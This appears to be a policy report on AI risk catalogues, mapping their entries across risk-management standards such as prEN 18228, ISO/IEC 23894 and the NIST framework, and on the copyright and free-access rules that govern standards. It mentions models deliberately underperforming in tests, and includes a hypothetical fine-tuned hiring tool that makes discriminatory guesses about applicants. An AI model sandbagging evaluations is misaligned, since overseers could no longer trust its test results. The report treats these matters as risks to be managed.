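The number of entries on a subject is an unreliable measure of its importance, partly because counting entries and counting documents can produce different rankings. In the 2025 edition of the repository, which had 1,612 risks from 65 documents, 8% of the risks concerned exposure to toxic content and 5% concerned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Yet only 33% of the documents discussed toxic content, while 57% discussed cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Toxic content probably has more entries because the documents that cover it divide it into more kinds.

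A few detailed documents can also have a large effect on a category's share. Multi-agent risks made up 3% of the entries in that edition, but these roughly 50 entries came from only about three documents. In the database of measures, NIST and the British government supplied 373 of the 831 entries, or 45%. The shares in the table above therefore depend heavily on what those two bodies chose to write about.

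The database of measures has only nine entries for model alignment, which means getting AI systems to follow human values and intentions, compared with 127 for testing and auditing. In a version of the July report that includes its full tables, MIT highlights how rarely the documents mention alignment, which it considers fundamental to preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It also warns that the number of entries may not reflect a measure's importance or how many organisations have adopted it.

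The risk repository does not record how likely or how severe each risk is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative refers people to a separate survey of experts on which risks matter most. When a committee uses a database as a checklist, the rare entries may be more useful, since its members have probably already thought of the common ones.

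## Translating entries between different definitions of risk

A committee that finds a useful entry in a catalogue still has to check that its own standard uses the entry's terms in the same way. For example, if a company buys insurance against lawsuits over dangerous medical advice from its chatbot, that can count as dealing with the risk in one tradition of risk management but not in another, because the insurance makes patients no safer.

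### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, and prEN 18228, JTC 21's draft standard on risk management for AI systems, both belong to the product-safety tradition. The draft went to national bodies for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a preview of the draft, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as the AI Act and Guide 51 do. The harm has to affect people's health or fundamental rights, and the draft's scope excludes the risks that organisations themselves face. In *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE, which sells consulting on the subject, describes the part about rights as new and says that standards such as ISO 14971 had concentrated on physical safety.

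In the ISO 31000 tradition, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's. The effect can be good or bad, so the possibility that a new AI product will sell far better than its maker expects is a risk in this sense, although a medical-device engineer would not call it one. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 23894, takes its terms from ISO 31000 and gives the purpose of risk management as creating and protecting value. It also notes that international standards define "risk" in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion. A webinar on the AI Act, with slides on artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024), drew the same contrast for companies that have to comply with the Act.

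The two traditions can lead to the same work. Under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations should consider an AI system's impact on stakeholders and consult outside groups, and a company that makes its users' safety an objective will treat an injury to a user as a bad effect on that objective. However, the company has some choice about its objectives, while prEN 18228 requires it to count the injury whatever its objectives are.

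The standards also use different terms for measures. Ziosi and colleagues point out that "risk reduction" in Guide 51 covers only steps that make harm less likely or less severe, while "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 also includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. The chatbot company's insurance counts as risk treatment because it transfers the company's risk, but it doesn't reduce anyone's risk of harm.

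Some documents need both meanings of "risk". CEN/CLC JTC 21's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, has one clause on risks to the quality management system itself, such as a shortage of expert staff, and another on the risks an AI system poses to people. It includes a note warning readers not to confuse the two kinds of risk.

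### From hazard to harm

The product-safety tradition breaks the route to an injury into steps. In prEN 18228 these are the hazard, the risk scenario, the hazardous situation and the harm.

In a kettle accident, for example, the boiling water is the *hazard*. A child pulling on the cord and tipping the kettle over is the *risk scenario*. The child is then in the path of the water, which is the *hazardous situation*, a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The burn is the *harm*. ISO 14971 does not use the term "risk scenario", but it places a "sequence of events" between the hazard and the hazardous situation. "Risk scenario" in prEN 18228 presumably serves the same purpose.

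The steps give a designer several places to intervene. A shorter cord makes the scenario less likely, and a locking lid keeps most of the water away from the child even if the kettle falls. They also make probability easier to estimate. An annex to ISO 14971 shows how to split it in two:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. If one kettle in 1,000 tips towards a child in a given year (an invented figure) and one in five of these accidents causes a burn, the probability of a burn is one in 5,000 per kettle per year.

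prEN 18228 defines harm more broadly than Guide 51 in one respect and more narrowly in another. It includes any interference with a fundamental right, even one that leaves the person no worse off. For example, reading someone's private information without consent interferes with their right to privacy even if it has no further consequences. Damage to property or the environment, however, counts only if it can in turn affect people's health or rights. The AI Standards Lab catalogue has no such condition, so its entry on AI's electricity use would fall outside prEN 18228 unless someone could trace an effect on people.

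The catalogue's "risk source" is harder to place among these steps because it is a broader term than "hazard". A risk source can be the hazard, something that causes the hazard, or an event in the risk scenario. The notes in prEN 18228 make a similar distinction for security, since a vulnerability can be the cause of a hazard. Gipiškis and colleagues write in a footnote that some standards use "hazard" and "hazardous situations" for essentially the same concept as "risk source". Treating the terms as equivalent is accurate enough for a checklist, but not for translating entries between definitions.

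Some of the catalogue's risk sources do not fit the word "hazard". Robust overfitting, for instance, is a reason adversarial training may fail to protect a model. A company following prEN 18228 would probably deal with it later, when checking that its risk controls work.

### One entry in three standards

According to the catalogue's entry "Degrading safety training due to benign fine-tuning", a model that a company has adapted through harmless fine-tuning can be more likely than the original to produce harmful or merely undesired outputs.

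A drafter needs a specific product to translate the entry. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on thousands of ordinary summaries of job applications from past years, and sells it as a tool for summarising new ones. Before fine-tuning, the model would usually refuse to guess at an applicant's health or family plans. The three versions below are illustrations and do not come from the bodies concerned.

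A version for **prEN 18228** has to fill in every step from hazard to harm:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that has become more willing to make discriminatory guesses about applicants |
| Risk scenario | The provider fine-tunes the model on old summaries, tests only whether the new summaries are accurate, and sells the tool. A recruiter asks it whether an applicant is likely to stay in the job. |
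| Hazardous situation | The model guesses from a gap in her CV that she will soon take maternity leave, and the recruiter reads this before choosing whom to interview |
| Harm | She loses the interview because of the guess, which interferes with her right not to suffer discrimination |

This version adds a victim and the circumstances in which she is harmed. Readers can see that an accuracy test would miss the problem and that the provider could also block such questions from recruiters. If the guess itself interferes with the applicant's privacy, the provider might have to count a harm even when the recruiter ignores the guess.

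The table is less general than the entry. Tools that mark exams or sort emergency calls would each need their own table. The table also leaves out outputs that are merely undesired, such as summaries in the wrong tone, because they harm nobody. It omits the developer of the original model too, because the draft is about AI systems and the provider here is the company that sells the hiring tool.

A version for **ISO/IEC 23894** could be much shorter:

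> Fine-tuning a model can weaken its safety training even when the data is harmless, so results from earlier tests may no longer hold. This uncertainty can affect the organisation's objectives, including treating applicants fairly, complying with the law and keeping customers' trust. Fine-tuning can also improve the product, and the organisation should consider both effects when it decides how to treat the risk.

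The text again includes summaries in the wrong tone, because they annoy customers. It also includes the benefit of fine-tuning for the first time, which helps a manager decide whether to fine-tune at all. It applies equally to the model's developer, the company selling the tool and the employer using it. However, the applicant is now one concern among several, and the company might respond with a contract that makes the model's developer pay for any lawsuits, which would protect the company but not the applicant.

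The **NIST AI Risk Management Framework**, a voluntary American framework, is harder to write for because it has no obvious place for an entry about one risk. It consists of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, reproduce many of these outcomes, and the entry on fine-tuning bears on at least four of them:

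| NIST outcome | What the entry becomes |
|---|---|
| Map 1.1, on purposes and context | Record who will fine-tune the model, with what data and for which uses |
| Map 5.1, on likelihood and magnitude of impacts | Estimate how probable a weakening of the safety training is and how much it would matter |
| Measure 1.1, on methods of measurement | Run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning |
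| Manage 1.3, on responses to risk | Decide whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk, and write down the plan |

NIST's concept of risk shares features with both traditions. Map 5.1 uses likelihood and magnitude, much as prEN 18228 uses probability and severity, but it covers beneficial impacts as well as harmful ones, as ISO 31000 does. Manage 1.3 also allows risks to be transferred or accepted.

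The NIST version turns a warning into tasks that a manager can assign. The catalogue entry's comparison of the fine-tuned model with the original, for example, becomes a test under Measure 1.1. But the tasks make sense only to someone who already knows the warning. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) similarly criticises the framework as a whole for guiding an organisation through risk management without specifying which risks to manage. NIST's separate profile for generative AI does name some, but a company that had never heard of the fine-tuning problem could still work through all four outcomes and write nothing about it.

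The original would be hard to recover from any of these versions. The table about the hiring tool leaves out that the problem affects fine-tuned models in general, and the ISO/IEC version leaves out how an applicant gets hurt. A committee would do better to keep the catalogue's description intact and put its own text beside it.

### What a crosswalk records

Rewriting hundreds of entries by hand for every standard is impractical. A crosswalk takes less work because it records which entries correspond instead of rewriting them. To be useful, it should also record how they correspond, since two entries can match in different ways.

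| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both terms cover the same things | "State of the art" in the AI Standards Lab catalogue and in prEN 18228 |
| Broader | One term covers everything the other does, and more | "Risk source" in the catalogue, compared with "hazard" in prEN 18228 |
| Narrower | The reverse of broader | "Risk reduction" in Guide 51, compared with "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 |
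| Related | The terms overlap or have some other connection, but neither contains the other | "Harm" in Guide 51 and in prEN 18228 |

"Same" is the easiest relation to get wrong, because terms with identical definitions can still differ in meaning. The definition of "hazard" in prEN 18228, as a potential source of harm, comes word for word from Guide 51, but the two documents define harm differently. A hiring tool that discriminates without injuring anyone is therefore a hazard under prEN 18228 but not under Guide 51.

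Crosswalks also go out of date. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 quotes a definition of harm from prEN 18228 that includes any damage to property or the environment. By May 2026 JTC 21 had narrowed that definition. Differences can also arise within weeks. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft on logging that went out for comment three weeks after prEN 18228, cites prEN 18228 as the source of its definition of "hazard" but attaches a different note. In prEN 18228 a cyber threat can be a hazard and a vulnerability can cause one. Under the logging draft's note, threats and vulnerabilities are hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. These documents all come from one committee, so a crosswalk between separate organisations should certainly give the version of each document it compares.

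Even clauses that a standard officially matches with those of another may differ in substance. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 has annexes that match its clauses with those of ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001. According to notes in the main text, several clauses are modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, and their objectives rest on different criteria because their purpose is compliance with the AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the question of which risks are unacceptable to context, contracts or the law, which is a reason to expect such differences.

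### How matches get lost

Mathematically, a crosswalk between list A and list B is a *relation*, a set R of pairs (a, b) in which entry a from A matches entry b from B. An entry can appear in several pairs or in none. The *coverage* of A is the share of its entries with at least one match:

coverage of A = (number of entries in A that appear in R) ÷ (number of entries in A)

Coverage, the share of a list's entries that have a match in another list, depends on which list is measured. If a list of ten security risks matches ten entries in a list of 100 general risks, coverage is 100% for the security list and 10% for the general list.

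People often have to combine crosswalks. If one table links list A to list B and another links list B to list C, they may be tempted to match an entry in A to an entry in C whenever some entry in B matches both.

| Mapping | Entries matched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| B to C | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| A to C through B | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| A to C, compared directly | 7 of 10 | 70% |

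Suppose that the eight matched entries in A each match a different entry in B, and that those eight entries in B include all three that have no match in C. Only five entries in A, or 50%, then have a match in C through B. Multiplying 80% by 75% would have given 60%, but the true figure could range from 50% to 80%, depending on which entries in B lack a match.

Comparing A with C directly would have revealed two more matches. In one case, C covers a subject that B omits. In the other, B's entry on the subject is worded so narrowly that nothing in C matches it.

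The five entries that do reach C may not all be real matches, because some relations do not survive a second step:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same |
| Narrower | Narrower | Narrower |
| Narrower | Broader | Nothing certain |
| Related | Related | Nothing certain |

Suppose that A has an entry on jailbreaks and C has one on the theft of model weights, and that both are narrower than B's entry on attacks against AI systems. Using B as a bridge links jailbreaks to theft, although the two need different measures. If two of the five matches in the example are of this kind, only three of the ten entries in A have a reliable match in C. SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies, guards against this by letting software chain "exact" matches but not "close" ones.

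High coverage can also be a sign that entries in C are too vague. If C contained an entry as vague as "the system may cause harm", every entry in A would match it and coverage would be 100%. Anyone who reports a coverage figure should therefore report how many matches are of each type.

### Mappings already in use

The AI Standards Lab once hoped to convert the profile by Barrett and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, into checklists. Version 1.1, from January 2025, adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of general-purpose models. Barrett and colleagues used NIST's outcomes as headings and put their guidance underneath, rather than writing a list and mapping it to the framework afterwards. They treat their guidance on eleven of the outcomes as high priority and as the minimum they expect of a developer.

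The headings make individual risks harder to find. When the team expanded its material on manipulation, deliberate underperformance in tests, models' awareness of their own situation, and labour market disruption, it placed each topic wholly or partly under Map 5.1. A crosswalk from the AI Standards Lab catalogue would match dozens of entries to that one outcome. Coverage would be high, but nearly all the matches would be "narrower".

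The Berkeley team published a separate mapping to standards and regulations. The 2025 edition added the final text of the AI Act and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. The team also tried out its guidance on existing foundation models. Such a trial can show whether the guidance is usable, but not whether another group would have drawn the same links between documents.

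IBM's AI Risk Atlas is closer to a catalogue. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit et al., 2026) describes it as sorting risks by whether they originate in training data, inference (when the model is running), output, non-technical matters, or the behaviour of AI agents. The entry on harmless fine-tuning could go under training data or output, depending on whether a mapper classified it by cause or result. IBM also offers open-source tools called Risk Atlas Nexus, which link the atlas's risks to entries in other lists, including those of NIST and OWASP.

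Auditors have built a similar resource, the Eticas taxonomy. It has 10 main risks, 21 subgroups and 70 narrower categories for tests, and it maps to the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, among others. According to its paper, the Chinese standards committee TC260 sorts risks by source rather than by kind of harm, so companies that work in several countries have to translate between the two systems.

### Vocabularies that software can read

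A program can read the rows of a spreadsheet but can't interpret them or relate them to another list. An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the possible relations between them, so that software can search and combine descriptions from different sources. Golpayegani and colleagues, at Trinity College Dublin, built an ontology called AIRO for AI systems and their risks. It defines 56 kinds of things, such as "risk source" and "risk control", and 61 relations, such as "has risk". A companion vocabulary, VAIR, adds 402 more specific concepts, including 118 purposes of AI systems, 44 risk sources and 20 risk controls.

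Work on AIRO began in 2021, when the AI Act was only a proposal, and covered seven versions of its text. Where the Act did not define a term, AIRO took a definition from an ISO or ISO/IEC standard. This raised the problem of the two meanings of risk, so AIRO uses its own definition, in which risk is a state of uncertainty about an AI system that has the potential to cause harm. It also separates a *consequence*, the direct outcome that affects objectives, from an *impact*, the resulting effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. In the hiring example, an unfair shortlist would be the consequence and the applicant's lost interview would be the impact. AIRO can therefore hold both the ISO/IEC 23894 version of the entry and most of the prEN 18228 version, which seems better than declaring one tradition correct.

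AIRO treats hazards and threats as two types of risk source. If a company labels its entries this way, a program can select only the hazards for a document based on prEN 18228 and include every risk source for one based on ISO/IEC 23894.

The vocabularies are of limited use for general-purpose models so far. Golpayegani and colleagues focused on AI systems, because the AI Act has different risk-management rules for models, and they do not claim that VAIR is comprehensive. VAIR has 44 risk sources, fewer than half the number in the AI Standards Lab catalogue, so many of the catalogue's entries would probably match only a broader term in VAIR or none.

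Other people have used both vocabularies. The team counted 22 publications that reused AIRO itself among the 63 citing its paper, and eight that reused VAIR among the 58 citing its paper. IBM's researchers built on AIRO for Risk Atlas Nexus. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has also added concepts from both vocabularies to its Data Privacy Vocabulary, after discussing whether each concept belonged there. Only two studies had reused AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary.

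Golpayegani and colleagues tested the vocabularies by using them to describe three systems: an invented tool for supervising exams, Uber's face-recognition check on its drivers, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence. They also used software to check the vocabularies for logical contradictions and common mistakes. These tests can show that the vocabularies are consistent and that their makers can apply them, but they did not measure whether two people describing the same system would choose the same terms. A committee relying on someone else's mapping would most want to know this. It could easily check its own crosswalk by having two members map the same twenty entries separately and counting how often they chose the same match and the same relation.

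## Copyright and licensing: how text gets into a standard and out again

A committee needs the right to copy a catalogue entry into its draft. Copyright in the wording normally belongs to whoever wrote it, and the standards body will want to edit and translate the text and sell the result. For example, if a member of JTC 21 wants to submit the AI Standards Lab's entry on slow data-centre connections, which give staff time to notice a theft of model weights, the standards body's rules and the licence the Lab chose determine what she has to sign and whom she has to ask.

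### What contributors sign

CEN's *Copyright*, a page of guidance for committees, explains how experts transfer to CEN the right to exploit whatever they contribute. They sign a list of participants that includes an "exploitation rights assignment statement", or make the assignment by email if they attend online. A separate agreement passes the rights to the national standards bodies, which can then sell the standards. CEN pays nothing for the assignment, and the published standard does not acknowledge individual contributions.

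CEN asks for signed assignments because Belgian law, which governs them, treats a standard as a collaborative work whose rights belong to its contributors. Without an assignment, CEN could not protect the text against copying. The assignment is exclusive, but an engineer who drafts a paragraph for a standard may still use it in her company's internal documents or in a scientific article. She may not sell it, and she keeps her "moral rights", which in many countries include the right to be named as the author.

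The member of JTC 21 did not write the Lab's entry, so she has no rights in it to assign. For outside material, CEN has a second document, a licence agreement that the copyright owner signs. The guidance recommends this agreement for all outside contributions and requires it when the material is a "significant element" of the standard. Material is significant if, without it, the standard would have to make the original document part of its requirements by reference. CEN suggests a rough threshold of more than 5% of the technical content, but calls the decision a matter of judgement and common sense.

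A single entry would rarely come near that figure. In a draft with 20,000 words of technical content, a 150-word entry makes up less than 1%. An annex of 40 such entries would make up 30%, and CEN would then expect a signature from the Lab. An expert who contributes copyrighted text of any length without the owner's permission has to tell the committee's secretary or convenor, and name the owner if known.

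ISO asks about copyright when someone proposes a new standard. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal from SC 42, shows the proposal form. Proposers can attach a draft, an outline or an existing document as the starting point, so they could in principle submit a whole catalogue. If the attachment includes copyrighted content, the proposer confirms that ISO has permission to use it in compliance with the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rules of procedure. The form also refers the proposer to a copyright declaration for participants in ISO's activities.

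The form requires permission but does not mention a transfer of ownership. A suitable public licence gives everyone permission in advance, so it might be enough for the proposer to confirm the statement truthfully. This is an inference from the form's wording, and ISO's lawyers might still ask for more.

### What each licence would allow

CEN's guidance does not mention public licences either, so the last column of this table is also an inference, based on comparing the terms of common licences with what CEN does with text.

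| Licence | Can a standards body edit and sell the text? | Main conditions | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | None | Nobody can give CEN exclusive rights in the text |
| CC BY | Yes | Credit the author, link to the licence and indicate changes | CEN does not acknowledge individual contributions |
| CC BY-SA ("share-alike") | Yes | As for CC BY, and release adapted text under the same licence | Buyers could copy and republish the adapted text |
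| CC BY-NC ("non-commercial") | It can edit the text but probably not sell it | As for CC BY, and no commercial use | National bodies sell standards |
| Permissive software licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 | Yes | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text | The notices have to accompany every copy |

A standard that reuses CC BY text must credit the source. CC BY accepts any reasonable form of credit, so a line in the standard's bibliography might be enough. But translations, national editions and later revisions must carry the credit too, and CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries. CC BY also forbids anyone who passes on the text from adding terms or technical locks that take away the reader's rights under the licence. If a standard containing one CC BY paragraph were sold with a notice against copying, the notice would need to exempt that paragraph and identify it for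 buyers.

Share-alike material is more awkward, and a standards body that depends on sales has little reason to risk using it. If JTC 21 edited a share-alike entry, anyone who bought the standard could put the edited entry online. It is also unclear how much of the standard the condition would cover, because a court might treat only the edited paragraph as an adaptation of the original, or the whole annex.

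The non-commercial condition depends on how the text is used rather than the type of organisation using it, so a standards body's non-profit status would probably not exempt it. Permissive software licences allow sales but are meant for code, so they would suit a test script attached to a standard better than a description of a risk.

A copyright owner can always give permission beyond what a licence grants. An author who has published a list under a non-commercial licence can still sign CEN's agreement for the same text. This is easy with one author but much harder with an open project to which dozens of people have contributed sentences, since someone would have to find them all, which is unnecessary if the text is under CC0.

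One disadvantage of CC0 is that CEN can't get exclusive rights to the text. The member of JTC 21 can give CEN a copy of the entry on slow connections, but everyone else may already use the same words. CEN could claim rights only in what its committee added, such as edits or the arrangement of an annex. This hardly matters for one paragraph, but a standard made up mostly of CC0 text would be harder to sell, since a competitor could assemble much of it from the free original.

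### How the AI Standards Lab divided its paper

Gipiškis and colleagues released their paper under CC BY 4.0, except for the catalogue itself and a short section on the process of safety engineering, which they released under CC0. Anyone may copy these two parts into another document and change them, with or without attribution. The member of JTC 21 could therefore submit the entry on slow connections without asking the Lab. If CEN still wanted the Lab's signature, the Lab would lose nothing by signing.

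The rest of the paper requires credit, including some parts that a committee might want. The proposed taxonomy, with its five questions about risk sources, is in an appendix and therefore under CC BY. The section that defines the paper's terms is also under CC BY, which is a little unfortunate because two committees that copy the same entry would benefit from copying the same definitions. This may not matter much in practice, since the definitions of harm, risk and risk source cite other documents, so the Lab may not own their wording, and a committee can usually express a one-sentence definition in its own words. It is also slightly unclear whether the dedication covers the flowchart in the process section, because it mentions that section's "entire text" but not the figure.

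CC0 releases only the rights held by whoever applies it. If an entry contained three sentences from a journal article, the article's copyright owner would still hold the rights to them after the Lab had put the entry in the public domain, and a standards body that printed them could face a claim. Gipiškis and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing the entries themselves. They say that published sources usually inspired the titles and descriptions, but that they avoided copying significant pieces of text. A committee that doesn't want to rely on this statement could quickly check a few entries with software that detects copied passages.

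### The OWASP and MIT terms

The OWASP AI Exchange, a guide to AI security whose text has gone to two standards bodies, also uses CC0. Under the *AI Exchange Charter*, people may use any part without attribution, although "it would be nice" if they credited or linked to the Exchange. The charter gives the project's position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and its roadmap includes feeding the text into work on the AI Act and an ISO standard on AI security. A licence that required credit would have made this harder, especially because the Exchange is an open collaboration with many potential copyright owners.

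The MIT databases allow reuse with attribution, so a committee that copies from them has roughly the same difficulty as with CC BY. They also contain other people's wording, which the other two lists mostly avoid, because the MIT researchers tried to keep the wording of their sources. The researchers can license only what they created, such as the categories they assigned to each risk. Whoever holds the copyright in the source paper still owns the sentence about the "software development toolchain of LLMs". Before pasting it into a draft, a committee would have to check that paper's licence, ask for permission or rewrite the sentence.

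Some rows in the MIT repository are easier to reuse because they come from the AI Standards Lab catalogue. A committee can copy the full entry from that catalogue under CC0.

### What a free licence leaves unsettled

Copyright protects the way someone has expressed an idea, but not the idea. A committee that reads about a risk in a share-alike or non-commercial list can describe the same risk in its own words without a licence. The Lab did this with the research literature. So a restrictive licence can't keep a risk out of a standard, but rewriting the description takes time. It also makes two committees less likely to end up with the same text, which is the closest form of interoperability.

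CC0 does not affect patents, whether they belong to the person who applies it or to someone else. A committee could lawfully copy a description of a method for detecting stolen model weights, and a company that followed the description might still need a licence from the method's inventor. For this reason, ISO's form has a separate question about known patented items, which someone who submits CC0 text still has to answer. The Creative Commons licences do not license patents either, but Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence from the contributors.

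CC0 also excludes trademarks. It lets a standards body print OWASP's text, but not use OWASP's logo or suggest that OWASP has approved the standard.

CC0's more serious disadvantage for risk management is that copied text becomes hard to trace. The Lab's entry on weapons, for example, describes what models could do in 2024. If a committee pasted it into an annex without naming the source, a reader in 2027 might take it for the committee's own recent assessment. The same reader might find similar text in an ISO document and conclude that two groups of experts had independently reached the same view. The bracketed citations to the Lab's evidence would also be meaningless outside the paper.

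Under CC0, a committee can still choose to name its source in the bibliography, with the date of the version it used. Outsiders have few other ways to find out where text came from, because experts may not reveal what is in a working draft. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Recording the origin of borrowed annexes would help with this and take little effort.

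### Who may read the finished standard

Standards bodies usually charge for standards, so an entry that anyone can download for free from the Lab can end up in a document that a small company has to buy. The company may still copy from the free version. Copying the entry from the standard is riskier, because the company can't easily tell which sentences the committee has changed.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made some standards free to read. In the first, Case C-588/21 P, two groups called Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, and the Commission had refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, explains the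 Court's reasoning that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that people must be able to read the rules they have to follow without first paying a private organisation.

The judgment did not put harmonised standards in the public domain, as Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) emphasised within two days. In a joint statement reported by Euronews (2024), CEN and CENELEC said that existing copyright rules could still limit what people do with a standard once they have it. A company may therefore be entitled to read a catalogue entry in a harmonised standard but need a licence to paste the committee's version into its staff handbook. The Lab's version is under CC0, so the company can paste it without a licence.

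Access also has practical limits. Replying to a request for a series of standards, the Commission said it had directed the applicant to a web page where they are available after logging in with an EU account (European Commission, 2025). For one of the standards, on environmental labels, it held only the cover and foreword in English. It could not produce the rest because the EU's law on access to documents covers what an institution holds.

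The second judgment, in Case C-155/24, came on 21 April 2026 and concerned international standards. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to check whether filter cigarettes exceeded the EU's limits for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. The directive that sets these limits refers to ISO standards for measuring the three substances, and the EU had not published those standards in its Official Journal. A court in Rotterdam had decided that the standards did not bind the foundation. The court also criticised the ISO method for taking too little account of how smokers cover part of the filter with their fingers or lips.

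According to the Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (CJEU, 2026), people in the foundation's position must have free access to the standards, and the EU must bear the costs of providing it, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the text. But the foundation had been able to read the standards. According to the operative part of the judgment, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (CJEU, 2026), it therefore could not insist on a different method of measurement merely because the Official Journal had not printed them.

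CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment. They pointed out that the Court had again not ruled on whether copyright in standards exists, and that it had left copyright protection untouched. This is more cautious and more accurate than the 2024 claim that copyright was not in question, because the Court confirmed neither side's view. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* reports that, in the two organisations' view, the judgment creates no immediate duty to publish the standards in the Official Journal.

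The judgments seem to divide AI standards into two groups. EN 18286, on quality management, supports the AI Act as a harmonised standard, so the reasoning of the 2024 judgment should apply to it. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, is voluntary, and nobody needs it to find out what EU law requires. Neither judgment clearly makes such a document free to read. The same catalogue entry could therefore be free to read in a European standard but cost money in an international one.

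### The action by ISO and IEC

On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to grant requests for access to international standards belonging to ISO and IEC. The two organisations think this goes further than the first judgment allows, and on 6 December they asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision. The General Court's notice of the case, *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), sets out their arguments.

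ISO and IEC argue that the 2024 judgment covered only harmonised European standards and that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest in disclosing international standards was strong enough. They also accuse the Commission of copying their works without permission or fair compensation. They say the Commission did more damage than necessary by offering the documents to anyone in the world, including people to whom EU law does not apply. ISO and IEC carry out tasks under a World Trade Organization agreement, and they argue that its members do not expect them to do this for free.

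The April 2026 judgment weakens the first argument, because the Court required free access to ISO standards that a directive makes binding. It may support the argument about compensation, because the Court also decided that the EU should bear the costs. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The dispute has already affected the supply of European standards. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, reports that nobody had provided a harmonised standard based on ISO or IEC text for citation in the Official Journal since March 2024. It predicts that the Commission will make more use of common specifications, technical rules the Commission adopts itself when harmonised standards are unavailable. A catalogue entry copied into one of these would be free to read, because the EU publishes its laws free of charge. However, the brief warns that the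 consultation safeguards are unclear, so the committees that now review such text might have less influence over it.

### Who pays for standards

Standards bodies defend their copyright mainly on grounds of cost. CEN's guidance begins with the need to fund the infrastructure that develops standards, and the assignment of rights exists for that purpose. The experts are volunteers, but running the committees, organising votes and editing the drafts costs money. The lawyers who helped the applicants in the first case also thought much was at stake, and according to Euronews they claimed in a press release that the outcome would require "a full reset" of the European system.

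So far the effect looks smaller. KAN reports that CEN and CENELEC had 24,982 European standards in the first quarter of 2026, of which 3,614 (about 14%) were harmonised. DIN offered 446 of the harmonised standards free of charge on its platform, which is about 12% of them and less than 2% of all the European standards.

Marion Winkenbach, who runs DIN's publishing company, told KAN that the ruling had not yet had a negative financial effect. One reason is that the European bodies interpret "access" narrowly. DIN lets people read the free standards online but charges them to download or print. Her statement therefore suggests that standards bodies can afford the current arrangement, but it is weak evidence that they could afford to give harmonised standards away completely.

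Other countries fund their standards bodies differently. Slovenia now pays for part of its national body's work from taxes so that harmonised standards can be free. The British, French and Spanish bodies earn most of their income from certification, test marks and training, and KAN describes their remaining income from selling documents as small. These examples count against the claim that standards bodies can't survive without sales. But a body that sells certificates has an interest in standards that require them, and DIN has stayed out of certification to protect its neutrality. DIN prefers to have ministries or industry associations sponsor free access to particular standards, and to sell software itself, such as an AI assistant that answers questions about standards.

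These models make little difference to catalogue writers. Standards bodies do not pay them in any case, and CC0 gives them no share of a standards body's sales. They can gain readers, but a paywall reduces how many people will see their text in its final form.

The EU may soon settle part of the question by legislation. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which would replace the one from 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The new regulation would write the Court's rulings on free access into law and create repositories where people could consult standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Guillaume Roty, the Commission's head of standards policy, had told a hearing in March that under the case law standards "should be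 public, free, and accessible" (EESC, 2026). The repositories would cover less than his statement suggests, since many standards have no connection with EU law.

The proposal would also let the Commission make greater use of technical specifications from outside the European standards organisations, under certain conditions. A document such as the OWASP AI Exchange might then support EU law without first becoming part of a CEN standard, although the conditions could easily rule out a text that anyone may change. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation. On 3 December, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business groups welcomed the proposal's aims but called for changes to give small firms stronger representation.

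## European standards for high-risk systems: where lists of risks fit

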